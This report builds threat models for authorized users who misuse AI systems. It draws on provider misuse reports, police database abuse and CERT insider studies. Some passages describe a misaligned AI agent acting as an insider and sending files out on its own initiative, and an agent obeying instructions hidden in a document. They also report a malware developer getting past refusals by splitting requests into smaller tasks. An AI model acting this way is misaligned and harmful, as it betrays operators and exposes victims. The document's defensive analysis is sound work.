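# Threat models for authorized users who misuse AI systems

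## Authorized users and insider threats: the basic ideas

An insider threat is the possibility that someone an organization has given access will use that access to do harm, deliberately or not. Security officials have long studied the problem in spies, saboteurs and dishonest employees. It now arises with AI systems too, because a person authorized to use one can still use it to harm an employer, a customer or a stranger.

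Suppose an engineer at a battery manufacturer has privately agreed to join a competitor. The manufacturer gives its staff an AI assistant that can search the company's files. Over three weeks, the engineer asks it to find the test results for a new cell, summarize them and list the suppliers, and then she takes the summaries home. She logs in with her own password and has permission to read every file the assistant opens, so she doesn't need to break into anything. Each request, on its own, resembles her normal work.

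This case involves two companies. The provider runs the AI model and offers access to it. The manufacturer is the deployer, meaning it gives its own staff access to an AI system, in this case one it bought. "Operator" means whichever company controls the system in question.

### Who counts as an insider

US government bodies use the word "insider" in at least two senses. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organizations on protecting themselves, uses a broad definition that covers anyone who has or once had permitted access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. By that definition, the engineer was an insider on her first day at work, long before the competitor called. The *insider* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition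 alongside a much narrower one, which covers only people who use their access in ways that those who granted it did not approve. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article by Shaw and Sellers in a CIA journal, adopts the Defense Department's 2013 definition, which goes further and makes harm to national security part of the word's meaning.

An insider is a person with authorized access to, or special knowledge of, an organization's systems, people or premises. This broad definition is better than one limited to wrongdoers because it includes the innocent majority, so we can ask what share of insiders do wrong. An authorized user is a person whom the operator of a system has permitted to use it, whatever that person then does with it.

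The term "insider threat" is also ambiguous. CISA uses it to mean the potential for an insider to cause harm. In *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the US military's networks, uses it to mean a person who causes harm. CISA's usage is preferable because DISA's turns a category of risk into an accusation.

Definitions of insider threat also differ on who is harmed. CISA's general definition concerns harm to the insider's own organization. One version in NIST's *insider threat* entry adds individuals and other organizations, while two others mention only the security of the United States. The addition matters a good deal for AI. The engineer harms her employer, but a chatbot customer who drafts fraudulent letters to pensioners harms the pensioners, and the provider may lose only a subscription. The White House's *National Insider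 Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) directed federal insider threat programs at "employees who may represent a threat to national security", not customers.

Misuse is the deliberate use of permitted access to harm others, including the operator, or to prepare that harm. This differs from breaking the operator's rules. An employee who plans a holiday with the company's assistant may break the rules without hurting anyone, while a chief executive who uses it to dig up material on a critic may break none, because they wrote the rules. Unauthorized disclosure is harder to classify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* pointed out that the 2012 policy put people who leak classified information under one heading with spies and terrorists. An operator's disapproval shows that a user went outside the permitted purpose, but not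 whether the disclosure did more harm than good, and the operator is not a neutral judge of that.

### Identity, permission and purpose

The engineer's case shows that proving who you are, having permission, and using that permission for its intended purpose are three separate things, though people often confuse them.

The Committee on National Security Systems, whose glossary standardizes security terms across US agencies, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization means the access privileges that a user holds, or the act of granting them. The computer authenticates the engineer when she types her password, and the assistant then checks whether her account is authorized to open the test results. Both checks can work correctly without establishing why she wants the file.

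The Committee defines an authorized user as a suitably cleared individual who needs access for a lawful government purpose. Somebody considers that purpose when granting access, but in most systems nobody considers it again each time the user opens a document. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for federal agencies, defines a breach to include cases in which an authorized user looks at personal data for a purpose other than the authorized one. A police officer who looked up a former partner in a vehicle database would commit a breach under this definition while remaining an authorized user.

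An AI assistant's log can provide slightly more evidence of intent. A conventional log shows that the engineer opened forty files, while the assistant's log also includes her requests in her own words. A request may show what she is trying to do, but she may equally be lying.

### Neighbors of the authorized misuser

An outside attacker has no permission to use the system. The Committee's glossary defines a hacker as an unauthorized user who attempts to gain access to a system, or succeeds. Passwords and firewalls exist to keep such people out, but they do not stop the engineer. DISA tells senior military leaders that traditional access controls will not stop insiders, because insiders already have access.

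Someone who steals an account passes the identity check as its owner. The owner is a victim, and the right response is to lock the thief out and give the account back. At first, the records may look the same as they would if the owner had misused the account. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. An operator that punishes users based on the logs alone will sometimes punish the victim of a theft.

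Careless users have permission and mean no harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people know the rule and ignore it, from accidents. SecureWorld describes a recent example in which CISA's own acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to department policy. This falls under "insider threat", which includes unintentional harm, but it isn't misuse, because nobody intended harm. The remedies are training and better tools.

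The last neighbor is the misaligned AI model. AI models increasingly act as agents, carrying out tasks with their own access to files and networks, and a model may pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its deployer intended, which researchers call misalignment. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat models in sensitive posts as potential insiders. They reduce insider risk to authorized access and damaging action, and find that both can apply to a model. They note that most existing US definitions cover only persons or "personnel". The narrower definition in NIST's glossary says "entity". Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer reach a similar conclusion in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust and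 remark that the definition works for AI once "entity" replaces "person".

They have a point about the definition. Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That is harder to accept if we want to learn from past cases, because the insider histories Shaw and Sellers collected involve drinking, debt, bereavement, grudges against managers and clumsy dismissals, none of which has an obvious counterpart in a language model. Martin and Mercer concede that early warning signs are even harder to specify for AI insiders than for human ones. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that misbehavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to models in use. Misaligned models need their own evidence and safeguards, and from here on "misuser" always means a human.

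When a person and an agent act together, it helps to ask who chose the harmful purpose. If the engineer orders an agent to gather the files for her new employer and it obeys, she is the misuser. If she asks for an ordinary progress report and the agent sends the files to an outside address on its own initiative, the model has acted against its operator. If the agent sends them because a stranger hid instructions in a document it read, the case is an outside attack, even though the traffic leaves from her account.

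### Hard cases at the boundary

A customer who opens an account with a public chatbot solely to write extortion messages is an authorized user from sign-up and becomes a misuser soon after. The provider offered access to anyone who accepted its terms, and a bad motive does not cancel that permission. Someone who lies to get into a program for vetted specialists is also an authorized user, because the operator granted them access, even if it was deceived. Shaw and Sellers describe how a troubled employee becomes a danger over time, in view of colleagues. A customer who arrives with a plan already made has no colleagues to notice a change, and no earlier period of harmless use to compare with.

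A former employee whose login still works can pass authentication, and the system still lists their old privileges, even though their authorization ended with the job. They are no longer an authorized user, but they are still an insider under CISA's definition, which covers anyone who "had" access, and they know where the valuable files are. The software will treat them as a current employee until someone removes their access, so the fix is administrative. In a revised guide to insider threats issued in September 2026, CISA recommends removing physical and remote access when an employer dismisses someone, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

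A teenager who uses a parent's chatbot account with the parent's permission is an authorized user if the operator's terms cover the household. If the terms restrict the account to one person, the teenager is unauthorized, though not a thief. Either way, the provider sees one account for two people. It lacks what the Committee's glossary calls individual accountability, the ability to tie a known user to the time, method and degree of access. Without this, a provider may ban the parent for what the teenager typed, or report the parent to the police.

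### Three settings

How much an operator can do about misuse depends on where the misuse happens. Three settings cover most of the ground.

| | Public AI service | AI tool inside an organization | AI developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The provider, often to anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms | The deployer, to employees and contractors it has chosen | The developer, as employer, according to the person's role |
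| What the operator knows about the user | Contact and payment details, perhaps a verified identity, and whatever the user types | Name, job, manager, current projects, disciplinary record | The same, along with the person's technical skills and part in building the model |
| What the operator can log | Conversations, uploads, times and network addresses | Conversations, plus email, file access and building entry on company systems | All of these, plus changes to code, training data and the model itself |
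| What sanctions it has | Refusing requests, limiting or closing the account, reporting to the police | Warning, withdrawal of access, dismissal, a lawsuit, reporting to the police | The same, though dismissal cannot take back what the person knows |

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those that come before an organization trusts someone, such as background checks, and those that come after, such as monitoring. An employer has both. A public service that admits nearly everyone has to rely on what it can observe afterward, which is limited to the conversation. For example, it cannot see whether a persuasive letter requested by a user goes to a tenant or to a fraud victim.

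When an authorized user works for an organization, knowledge about that user exists, but it may be split between two companies. A battery manufacturer, for example, knows that one of its engineers has resigned. The AI provider may have her conversations, if the contract lets it keep them, but not know which employee wrote them or whether she is about to leave. Unless the two companies share information, neither can connect the conversations to the resignation.

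The developer's own staff have the most access, because some of them can change the model, while customers can only send it requests. Some of those employees may also administer the logs, so monitoring that works on other users may not work on them. Security Today reports that CISA's revised guide warns of insiders who poison training data by adding corrupted examples, or who alter the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the new AI material more narrowly, as dealing with AI used to manipulate or deceive. Both accounts describe a guide for employers in general, and it seems to offer little that is specific to companies that build frontier models.

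### Four working terms

A threat model specifies who might do harm, what access they have, how they would do it, whom they would harm, and what would be visible beforehand. For the manufacturer, one entry might describe an engineer who is about to leave and can search project files through the assistant. She collects trade secrets by asking for summaries, which harms her employer, and her searches spread beyond her own projects shortly before she resigns. A security team can't act on an entry that lists only "malicious users". The provider of a public chatbot can often describe the access and methods quite well but can say very little about who might do harm.

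The visible part of that entry is a precursor, which is observable behavior that comes before a harmful act and may warn of it. The Committee's glossary defines a similar term, "indicator", as an action that an adversary might be expected to take in preparing an attack. Precursors also include behavior that isn't preparation, such as a bitter quarrel with a manager, which has a place in the critical pathway, Shaw and Sellers's model of what builds up before an insider acts. The definition needs the word "may" because the same behavior can be innocent. For example, engineers also search widely when they start a new project.

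The base rate is the share of a population that is planning or doing the harm in question. For the manufacturer, it is the share of people with access to the assistant who are collecting files for a competitor. It is easy to confuse with other proportions, such as the share of staff who look suspicious or the share of known culprits who gave some sign beforehand. It is also hard to establish, because people who are never caught are missing from any count of cases.

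Least privilege is the rule that each user gets only the access their task requires. Unlike the search for precursors, it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. If the assistant had searched only the projects the engineer was assigned to, she would have taken less out of the building. The restriction would also have inconvenienced her honest colleagues, who would have had to ask each time they needed a result from a neighboring project.

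## Which authorized users cause harm, and with what access

The engineer who takes battery test results to a competitor is one entry in a threat model. A hospital, a police force or a chatbot provider would need other entries, but each entry covers the same seven points: the actor's role and circumstances; who authorized that person, and on what terms; the motive; what the person can do with the AI system that they couldn't do without it; the victim; the severity of the harm; and what would be visible beforehand, and to whom.

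AI systems give misusers two kinds of capability. They can provide access to data, as when the engineer's assistant searches the company's files, or they can provide skill or labor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, reaching roughly 25 million SIM cards. The phone records came from the country's mobile networks, and Claude did the work of a software team. Workplace assistants tend to provide data and public chatbots tend to provide labor, so the same model can be dangerous for different reasons depending on where it is deployed.

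Severity depends on how badly each victim suffers, how many victims there are and whether anyone can reverse the damage. Anthropic closed the Mali consultant's account, but the intelligence service had already installed the platform on its own computers, so the ban did not shut the platform down.

### Who gets hurt

The classic insider harms the employer or government that granted the access, and often holds a grudge against it. Most people who misuse a public chatbot have no quarrel with the company that runs it. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that defrauded men in Indonesia. Its staff used ChatGPT for the scam itself and for their bookkeeping and website, and some asked it for tax advice.

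An employer can sometimes notice that an employee resents it, but a provider would learn very little by looking for customers who resent it. The victim's position also affects who reports the harm. A company whose designs leak has a motive to investigate, and it holds the logs. A man who has lost his savings to a romance scam may not know that an AI model wrote any of the messages. He may go to his bank or the police, who don't have the conversations, while the provider, which does have them, may never hear about the fraud.

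Customers sometimes harm the provider, and employees often harm outsiders. Anthropic, for example, accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train competing models. When a police officer looks up a former girlfriend, she is the intended target, although the force's reputation also suffers. What a system holds or can produce is therefore a better guide to the likely victim than whether the user is an employee or a customer. Access to designs and source code puts the employer at risk, while access to personal records puts the people in them at risk. A general-purpose system that writes text and code can help a user harm almost anyone.

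### Types of misuser and the cases behind them

Departing or disgruntled employees are the most familiar type in insider research, but they rarely appear in what AI providers publish. Anthropic sorts its 2026 cases into cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. None of those categories covers an employee who uses a company's own assistant to harm it. The lack of published cases doesn't show that this is rare, because a provider that screens for weapons and fraud is unlikely to notice a request to summarize test results, and an employer that catches a thief has good reasons to keep quiet. For now, the entry for this type has to rely on cases from before AI assistants.

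A vetted specialist is someone, such as a biologist or security tester, for whom a provider lifts restrictions that apply to everyone else. Documented cases of specialists who passed vetting and then did harm are hard to find. The nearest ones in Anthropic's report concern working scientists whose purposes are unclear. One researcher with a credible institutional background exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, work that could help identify a natural pandemic strain early or help someone create one. Another, who was redesigning toxins for a national research program, told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which could be concealment or ordinary discretion about state-funded work. Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Vetting could have confirmed their profession, which was not in doubt, but might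 not have revealed their purposes.

Security testers and attackers can also be the same people. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

Customers who commit fraud are much better documented. In the Cambodian operation, social media ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent each target to the messaging app Telegram, where "mentors" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to generate daily reports. Those reports, which any reader would have recognized as evidence of a crime, gave each victim a "kill" value,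 meaning the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end.

A dating-app network in Anthropic's report was harder to recognize. A studio in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human and hired real people to handle the video calls. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single conversation. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had reported a romance scam bot among other fraud cases, including a store for stolen payment cards and services that sold synthetic identities.

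There is less public information about customers who plan violence, but they drew wide attention after a person who had used ChatGPT carried out the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

State-linked operators also hold ordinary accounts. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, but they had attracted almost no attention. ChatGPT had done little more than copyedit, but the user's documents revealed a program with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake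 accounts.

These operators, unlike the others, are doing their jobs. In Anthropic's report, a Chinese state security bureau wrote a staff manual on using Claude, including a prompt that told it to play an intelligence analyst. Two Iranian units used Claude across 16 accounts to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested people's identities. Looking for stress, debt or resentment wouldn't help find such people, because their organizations approve of what they do.

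### What provider reports can establish

Provider reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also had to learn of each case first, and its *Threat Intelligence* page lists the routes as detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources. A Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic came to light after a tip from outside investigators, and a Kenyan social media campaign came to light after a tip from OpenAI. Misuse that nobody screens for or reports stays out of the sample, which may be why the departing employee is missing from it.

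Datasets larger than a handful of case studies help only partly. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The set includes only accounts the company caught, so the analysis can't show how many it missed. A sweep in the 2026 report comes closer to a base rate. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which appeared to be ordinary civilian science.

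The evidence within each case is also limited. OpenAI's suggestion that the Cambodian scammers made thousands of dollars a day is based on what the scammers typed, which the company could not verify. An official writing a status report for superiors has reasons to exaggerate, but some of the Chinese user's claims have outside support. For example, the user described operators faking a dissident's death with an obituary and photos of a gravestone, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023.

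Both companies also have policies to promote. Anthropic concludes from its toxin cases that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. The cases support its narrower point that filters can't reliably detect a scientist's intent, but none of them tests whether vetting would do better. The reports are more convincing where they record the companies' own failures. For example, an Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

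Counting misuse by authorized users requires first deciding which users were authorized. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report was an outside attacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, the codes that let software run on a paying customer's account. Other users bought access from resellers that Anthropic had not approved. People who hid their location to open accounts from countries Anthropic doesn't serve are harder to classify. They got their accounts from Anthropic, but under false pretenses, like an applicant who lies to get into a program for specialists.

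### Officials who looked up people they knew

Snooping by employees is much better documented, because police forces and intelligence agencies have long given large numbers of people powerful search tools. Some of those tools now use AI. Flock, an American company, makes cameras that use image recognition to read the license plates of passing cars. The plates go into a database, where an officer can search for any plate without a warrant. One police chief near Atlanta searched for the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter, which the former girlfriend learned when he told her in a text message. According to search logs collected by a public website, he searched for their plates roughly 600 times.

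The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer was spying on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* (2016) examined misuse of older databases of criminal histories and driver records, requesting records from all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments. It found more than 325 instances between 2013 and 2015 in which misuse led to a firing, suspension or resignation, more than 250 that brought a reprimand or other light discipline, and more than 90 in which the records didn't specify the penalty. Most of the motives it described were personal, but a few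 officers did it for money, including a retired New York sergeant who received probation for selling information from an FBI database to a private investigator.

All of these are undercounts. Some departments gave the Associated Press no records, and a database administrator in Illinois explained that if an agency runs 10,000 queries in a month, nobody can tell which were improper unless someone complains. Complaints seem to have exposed most of the known plate-reader cases. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over such cameras, keeps a running list, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, which attributes only a few of its dozens of cases to internal investigations. Most came to light when a victim went to the police, usually about stalking in general. The firm's fuller database, which also covers other kinds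 of abuse, opened in August 2026 with more than 100 alleged cases, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

Several entries in the list show that logs can expose misuse when somebody reads them. An audit in Little Rock, Arkansas, found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. In Florida, reporters found a deputy's 300 searches for one woman in data that his own department held. By contrast, a Texas officer is under indictment over an alleged 10,000 or more searches aimed at a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, and nothing stopped him in the first few thousand.

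The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In a letter to a senator, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since January 2003. In seven of them, the analyst had searched for or eavesdropped on a spouse, a partner or an ex. Five cases were discovered through the person's own admission or a polygraph examination, four through audits of search logs, and one because a woman suspected her lover was listening to her calls. The inspector general didn't explain how the other two were discovered.

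Misuse took anywhere from days to years to come to light. An audit caught a service member four days after he searched for six of an ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. Another employee looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 and disclosed it in 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph. The man whose lover grew suspicious had by then been monitoring women's phones for about five years.

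Some critics thought the total far too low to be useful. Emptywheel's *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013), whose title uses a nickname for spying on lovers, called the data "pretty meaningless". The post pointed to the NSA's internal reporting, in which about 9% of violations involved a rule that the analyst knew. Knowingly breaking a rule doesn't always cause harm, so the 9% doesn't measure harmful misuse either. Even the list of 12 includes an analyst who queried a country's phone numbers to practice its language. The post also noted that half of the 12 seemed to work for other agencies, so the organization that ran the system was not always the one that employed and knew the user. Similarly, an AI provider runs the system, but the deployer is more likely to know the user.

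Estimates of how common this kind of misuse is vary widely. Flock has about 140,000 active users, and 46 of the Post's cases involved its cameras, or roughly one accused user per 3,000. In Minnesota, a 2013 legislative audit that the Associated Press cites found that more than half of the 11,000 law enforcement personnel using a driver database had made searches that appeared questionable. The true rate of harmful misuse probably lies between these figures, because the first counts people whom authorities accused, while the second counts people whose searches looked odd to an auditor.

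An employer that deploys an AI assistant could use most of the methods that exposed these officials, such as auditing logs, interviewing staff and hearing from colleagues. The provider of a public chatbot can also audit logs, but it doesn't hold security interviews where a customer might confess, and a victim who suspects a former partner has no particular reason to contact the provider.

### One model in a hospital and in public

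Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant that can search patient records with the same permissions as the employee using it. QA, a training company, warns in a sponsored post that AI agents often run this way. A ward clerk who can open any patient's record can then use the assistant to search all of them. The clerk is in a custody dispute with a former partner, who is also a patient, and asks the assistant to list her appointments since March and the reason for each. The table has every field filled in for this case and for the same clerk using the same model at home as a public chatbot.

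| | Assistant with access to hospital records | Same model as a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A ward clerk in a custody dispute with a patient | An account holder who may or may not mention the dispute |
| Source of authorization | The hospital, which hired the clerk and opened the records to that role | The provider, which accepts anyone who agrees to its terms |
| Motive | Material to use in court, or control over her | The same, but the provider knows only what the user types |
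| Capability gained | Private medical facts and a new address, drawn from dozens of documents in seconds | Writing and advice, such as a convincing message that poses as a clinic and asks her to confirm her address |
| Victim | The former partner, and to a lesser degree the hospital, which owes her confidentiality | The former partner, who has no dealings with the provider |
| Severity | One victim, possibly in physical danger, and nobody can take the address back | As serious for her if the trick works, though it may fail |
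| Visible beforehand | Questions about a patient on another ward, or a child whose record lists both parents | The wording of the request and any earlier messages about her |

In the hospital, most of the danger comes from access to the records. The clerk could already open them one by one before the hospital had the assistant, but the assistant spares the clerk the reading and may find a detail the clerk would have missed. Removing access to the records would eliminate that danger, however capable the model is. The public chatbot has no such records, and its user gains the model's ability to write, which every other customer also needs.

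The hospital can also check facts beyond the clerk's wording, such as which ward the patient is on and whether anyone had asked the clerk to rebook her appointment. The provider has to judge the request by its text. Someone who asks how to find where a former partner now lives may be planning to harass her, or may be frightened and want to know how far away an abuser is.

Changing one field can change several others. If the clerk's motive were money, the victims might be thousands of patients, and the number of records opened would be a much clearer sign of misuse than a few questions about one woman. If the hospital also let the assistant edit records, the clerk could cancel her appointments or redirect her letters, and this new capability would call for its own entry.

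## What past insiders did before they acted

In the hospital example, the only signs beforehand were a few questions typed into an assistant. There is a longer record of the signs employees gave before they attacked or defrauded their employers. The most detailed studies cover incidents from 1996 to 2002.

### The sabotage study

In 2002 the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University, began a study of about 150 cases in which insiders had misused computer systems. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 incidents of sabotage in the United States, nearly two-thirds of them against information and telecommunications companies.

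One saboteur, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer, resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran production onto a single server and bullied a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. The company fired him for abusing his coworkers. A logic bomb, hidden code set to run later, then deleted the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

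The researchers traced each incident backward, from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They read investigative files, court records and news articles, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and answered several hundred questions about each case. They interviewed only one of the insiders. Few files had answers to every question, so each percentage covers only the cases with information on that point. Unless the researchers noted otherwise, at least nine in ten of the 49 cases had that information.

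In 92% of cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the sabotage, most often the loss of a job (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%), or a demotion or transfer (13%). Eighty-five percent of the insiders held a grievance, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly for revenge. The revenge figure is high partly because the researchers included only incidents in which the main goal was to damage the organization or hurt a particular person, and excluded those in which the main motive was money or theft.

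Eighty percent of the insiders had also worried or annoyed someone beforehand by arriving late, skipping work, arguing with coworkers or doing the job badly, and somebody at work had noticed in 97% of those cases. Fewer had faced disciplinary action (31% of the 42 insiders for whom the researchers had that information). Although 85% held a grievance, colleagues and others saw only 57% as disgruntled, so some of the resentment evidently stayed hidden.

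Sixty-two percent of the insiders planned the harm. Forty-seven percent took some overt step to prepare, such as stealing backup copies, and 27% took technical steps, such as building and testing a logic bomb. The planning was noticeable in 37% of cases. In 31%, other people, usually coworkers, knew something about the insider's plans, intentions or activities.

How the insiders showed warning signs matters to anyone looking for such signs in computer records. Fifty-eight percent told others about negative feelings, a grievance or an interest in causing harm. Of these, 92% did so aloud and only 12%, or about three people, by email. Planning, by contrast, was noticeable online in almost nine out of ten cases where it was noticeable at all.

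Few of these insiders put their feelings in writing, but one support technician told his employer by email that he would do an unwanted task "with very little effort and no attention to detail". After he resigned, the owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. He wrote to a relative and a former coworker that he meant to harm the company. Several weeks after leaving, he used fake accounts he had created to change the administrative passwords and delete the billing system.

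All of these figures describe people who attacked. The researchers had no comparison group of employees who argued with coworkers, lost a promotion and did nothing worse, so an employer cannot use the 80% who behaved worryingly to estimate how many worrying employees will become saboteurs. The cases also came from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, which leave out whatever employers kept private.

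### Fraud looks different

Two companion studies also worked backward from incidents, each in a particular sector. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues' *Insider Threat Study* (2004) examined banking and finance, and the U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* (2008) examined government agencies and their contractors. Most incidents in both studies were fraud, and the insiders looked quite different from the saboteurs.

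| | Sabotage, all sectors | Banking and finance | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and insiders | 49 incidents | 23 incidents, 26 insiders | 36 incidents, 38 insiders |
| Acted for revenge | 84% | 23% | 24% |
| Acted for money | Left out where it was the main motive | 81% | 54% |
| Had shown concerning behavior | 80% | 27%, or 39% of the 18 insiders with information | 43% |
| Planned in advance | 62% | 81% | 88% |
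| Someone else knew something | 31% | 85% | 58% |

Many of the fraudsters seemed to be good employees. In the finance cases, managers or coworkers considered only 15% of the insiders difficult to manage. One was a well-paid top salesman who committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service. In the government study, 84% of insiders had no recorded violation of their organization's policies. In 79% of cases there was no indication that others saw the insider as disgruntled, so an employer watching for disgruntled employees would have missed most of them.

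More people knew about the frauds in advance than about the sabotage, but they were often accomplices or stood to benefit, so they had little reason to warn anyone. In one government case, a woman asked her friend, a clerk at a motor vehicles department, for a license for her son, who did not meet the requirements. The clerk agreed for a fee, and the two women then looked for more customers. In another case, a police communications officer was looking up driver records for money when she discovered that she could also edit them. She then created more than 195 licenses over two years. The researchers describe no grievance in either case.

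The battery engineer who takes test results to a competitor is more like these people than like the saboteurs. She wants to do well in her next job, and she may like her current colleagues.

The finance study found that insiders' planning was noticeable in 31% of financial-sector cases and that others knew about it in 85%. Shaw and Sellers cite that study but give 37% and 31%, which are the sabotage study's figures. Their mistake understates how often somebody else knew about a financial crime.

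Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of infrastructure sabotage. Their citation for this figure leads, through two uses of "ibid.", to an article on espionage, though they may have meant an unpublished 2010 manuscript on insider cases. Keeney and colleagues found a much lower share. In their study, 59% of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors, and employers had fired 48% of those, so dismissed workers made up just over a quarter of all the saboteurs.

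### How sabotage builds up

CERT researchers later tried to explain how a dissatisfied employee becomes a saboteur. In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) used the 30 sabotage cases with the most complete files to model how the causes reinforce one another.

In their account, an employee with certain predispositions gets used to some freedom, such as sole control of the network, and comes to expect more of it. Then the employee loses that freedom, perhaps because a new supervisor enforces a rule that everyone had ignored, or is disappointed in another way, such as by a smaller bonus than expected. The employee becomes resentful and starts missing work or quarreling. Managers respond with sanctions, which can stop the bad behavior or deepen the resentment, depending largely on the person. If the resentment deepens,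 the employee may begin technical preparations, such as sabotaging backups or creating secret accounts, which make later preparations harder to notice.

The model also includes what Moore and colleagues call the trust trap. Managers who trust their staff tend to let monitoring lapse, so they discover fewer warning signs, which seems to confirm that the trust was justified. This is plausible, but it leaves out the harm that monitoring can do. The researchers' list of things that disappointed these employees includes violations of privacy at work and limits on what they could do online, so heavier monitoring might produce some of the resentment it is meant to detect.

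All 30 insiders in the study by Moore and colleagues had relevant predispositions and unmet expectations, 97% had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers, and 87% had taken technical steps that the organization failed to detect. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sample favors well-documented cases, and a case is more likely to be well documented if somebody noticed something. The categories are also very broad. Predispositions include poor personal hygiene, and unmet expectations include a disappointing salary, which would apply to many employees in most offices. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons do not generalize with any confidence to other cases. Their recommended countermeasures rest on expert opinion, because the files rarely showed what would have worked.

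### The critical pathway

Insider threat programs use the critical pathway to look for signs of risk, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Critical Pathway to Insider Risk* (2024), a notice for a talk on the model. Shaw and Sellers drew it from studies of spies, leakers and violent employees as well as saboteurs. It has four components, which tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions are what someone brings to the job: a psychiatric or medical condition that affects judgment, trouble getting along with others, earlier rule-breaking, or ties to people with hostile interests. For example, a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies found that 20 had difficulties with alcohol.
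2. Stressors are events that demand adjustment, such as a bereavement, a debt or a bad performance review. They put particular pressure on people who already have the predispositions.
3. Concerning behaviors are the visible results, including quarrels, security violations, unreported foreign travel and financial misconduct. A personality problem that shows itself during employment counts here, while the same problem before hiring counts as a predisposition.
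4. Problematic organizational responses are what managers do, or fail to do, about the first three. They may ignore the person, investigate clumsily or dismiss them in a way that makes matters worse.

The organizational response deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the part an employer controls. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and after his capture he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

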